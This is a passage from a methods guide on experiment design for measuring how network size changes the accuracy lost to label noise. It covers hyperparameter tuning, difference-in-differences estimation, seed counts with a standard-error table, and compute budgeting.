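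7. Whole curves of training loss, memorised fraction and clean-test accuracy for every run, and a count of failed runs.

Giving every model size the same number of tuning trials doesn't always tune them equally well. If good settings make up 20% of the search range, 20 random trials have a 99% chance of hitting one. If they make up only 5%, the chance falls to 64%. A size that is more sensitive to its settings will tend to be tuned worse. Plotting accuracy against learning rate for every size would reveal this, and the experimenter should widen the range wherever the best value lies at its edge. Rules for transferring learning rates can narrow the search, but they don't replace it.

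Whole curves let readers apply several matching rules to one set of runs. If both networks in the invented example train for 100 epochs, readers can compare them at equal epochs, equal compute, equal training loss or each network's best epoch. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) reports that a run's lowest evaluation loss varies much less with hyperparameters than the full curve does. This makes the lowest loss a good summary number, but it would hide whether a network keeps its best accuracy or later loses it.

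Curves are less reliable when the learning rate falls during training, because a checkpoint at epoch 10 of a 100-epoch schedule is not the same as a finished 10-epoch run. *Scaling Collider Event Generation with Residual-Quantized Tokens* (2026) reads equal-compute comparisons off existing curves and names this as the main difficulty. Noisy labels could make the problem worse, because the learning rate affects how readily a network memorises. *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) uses a single run per size, in which the learning rate warms up, stays constant for a long phase and then decays. An experimenter could branch off a short decay from several points in the constant phase to get finished models for several budgets without starting again each time.

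### Estimating the effect and its precision

The natural estimate is a difference in differences. Let A be average clean-test accuracy, with subscripts for the large or small network and for noisy or clean training. Then

Δ = (A_large,noisy − A_large,clean) − (A_small,noisy − A_small,clean).

A positive Δ means the large network lost less accuracy than the small one. If the large network loses 12 points and the small one loses 10, Δ is −12 − (−10) = −2 points.

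The subtraction removes anything that shifts a network's clean and noisy accuracy equally, such as a general advantage of larger networks, but not a confound that acts differently under noise. If noise lowers the best learning rate, a shared rate can produce a false Δ no matter how many seeds the experimenter runs. Δ also depends on the scale used to measure performance, and a ratio of error rates can rank the same networks in the opposite order.

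Each of the four averages has its own random error. If single runs have a standard deviation of σ and each cell has n independent seeds, the variance of Δ is 4σ²/n, so

standard error = 2σ/√n.

With σ = 1.5 points and four seeds per cell, this is 1.5 points. The table shows what more or fewer seeds would achieve.

| Seeds per cell | Runs in total | Standard error | 95% confidence interval | Smallest true effect found 80% of the time |
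|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.1 points | ±5.9 | about 8 points |
| 4 | 16 | 1.5 points | ±3.3 | about 4.6 points |
| 8 | 32 | 1.1 points | ±2.2 | about 3.1 points |
| 16 | 64 | 0.75 points | ±1.5 | about 2.1 points |

A study with four seeds would almost always detect the 26-point artefact in the invented example, but would miss the 4-point one about three times in ten. With only two seeds, finding no significant effect of size is very weak evidence that there is none.

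Runs with noisy labels often vary more than clean ones. If σ is 2.5 points with noise and 0.5 without, four seeds in every cell give a standard error of 1.8 points. Using six noisy and two clean runs per size instead lowers it to 1.5 with the same total number of runs. A pilot study can provide rough values of σ. For clean pretraining, researchers can also use *PolyPythias* (2025), which has ten seeds for each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters.

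Pairing runs can reduce the standard error further. If each noisy run shares a seed with a clean run and their accuracies have a correlation of ρ, the standard error becomes 2σ√((1 − ρ)/n). A correlation of 0.5 would reduce it from 1.5 to 1.1 points. Using the same wrong labels at every size has a similar benefit, because an unusually harmful set of labels then affects all the networks.

Testing sizes between the extremes can reveal a peak or dip in the middle. For example, two sizes on either side of a double descent peak could have equal accuracy drops even though a size between them did much worse. The extra sizes add little precision, however. With four sizes evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale over a factor of ten, a straight-line fit estimates the change in accuracy drop with a standard error of 1.4 points, compared with 1.5 for the two extremes alone.

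### Cost and what to drop first

Let one run of the smallest network on the full dataset cost one unit. Take four sizes, with 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the smallest number of parameters, two datasets, one a quarter of the other, three noise rates and four seeds. The main runs then cost

(1 + 2 + 5 + 10) × 1.25 × 3 × 4 = 270 units,

and the largest network accounts for more than half of that. Twenty tuning trials per cell cost another 1,350 units, so tuning is five times as expensive as the experiment itself.

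A small laboratory can first drop the second dataset and limit its conclusion to the remaining one. It can then drop the middle noise rate and one of the middle sizes, and tune only the learning rate. With three sizes of 1, 3 and 10, two noise rates, and four seeds and five learning rates per cell, the main runs take 112 units of compute and tuning takes 140. The total of 252 is about a sixth of the original 1,620. Dropping the remaining middle size would save only 54 more units, and the experiment could no longer detect a peak between the smallest and largest sizes.

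*Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* saved compute by checking its key findings at other model sizes with targeted experiments instead of repeating every experiment. For label noise, each check needs both a clean run and a noisy run to measure the accuracy drop.

Stretching the range of sizes much beyond tenfold is rarely worthwhile. If the effect grows with the logarithm of size and both networks get equal numbers of seeds and epochs, a fixed compute budget gives the clearest result when the larger network is about nine times the size of the smaller. Any ratio between 5 and 20 is nearly as good.

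Researchers who need to scale down an experiment should drop the matching clean-label runs and the separate learning rates for each size and noise rate last, because more seeds can't correct the bias from leaving them out. Using the same wrong labels for every model size takes no extra compute, and recording the training curves takes little.

Shortening every run to save compute is riskier than it appears. In the invented example, stopping both networks at 20 epochs would cut training by 80%, but the small network would be at its best and the large one well past its own. The large network would look much worse, even though the gap shrinks to 4 points by epoch 100 and disappears by epoch 200.
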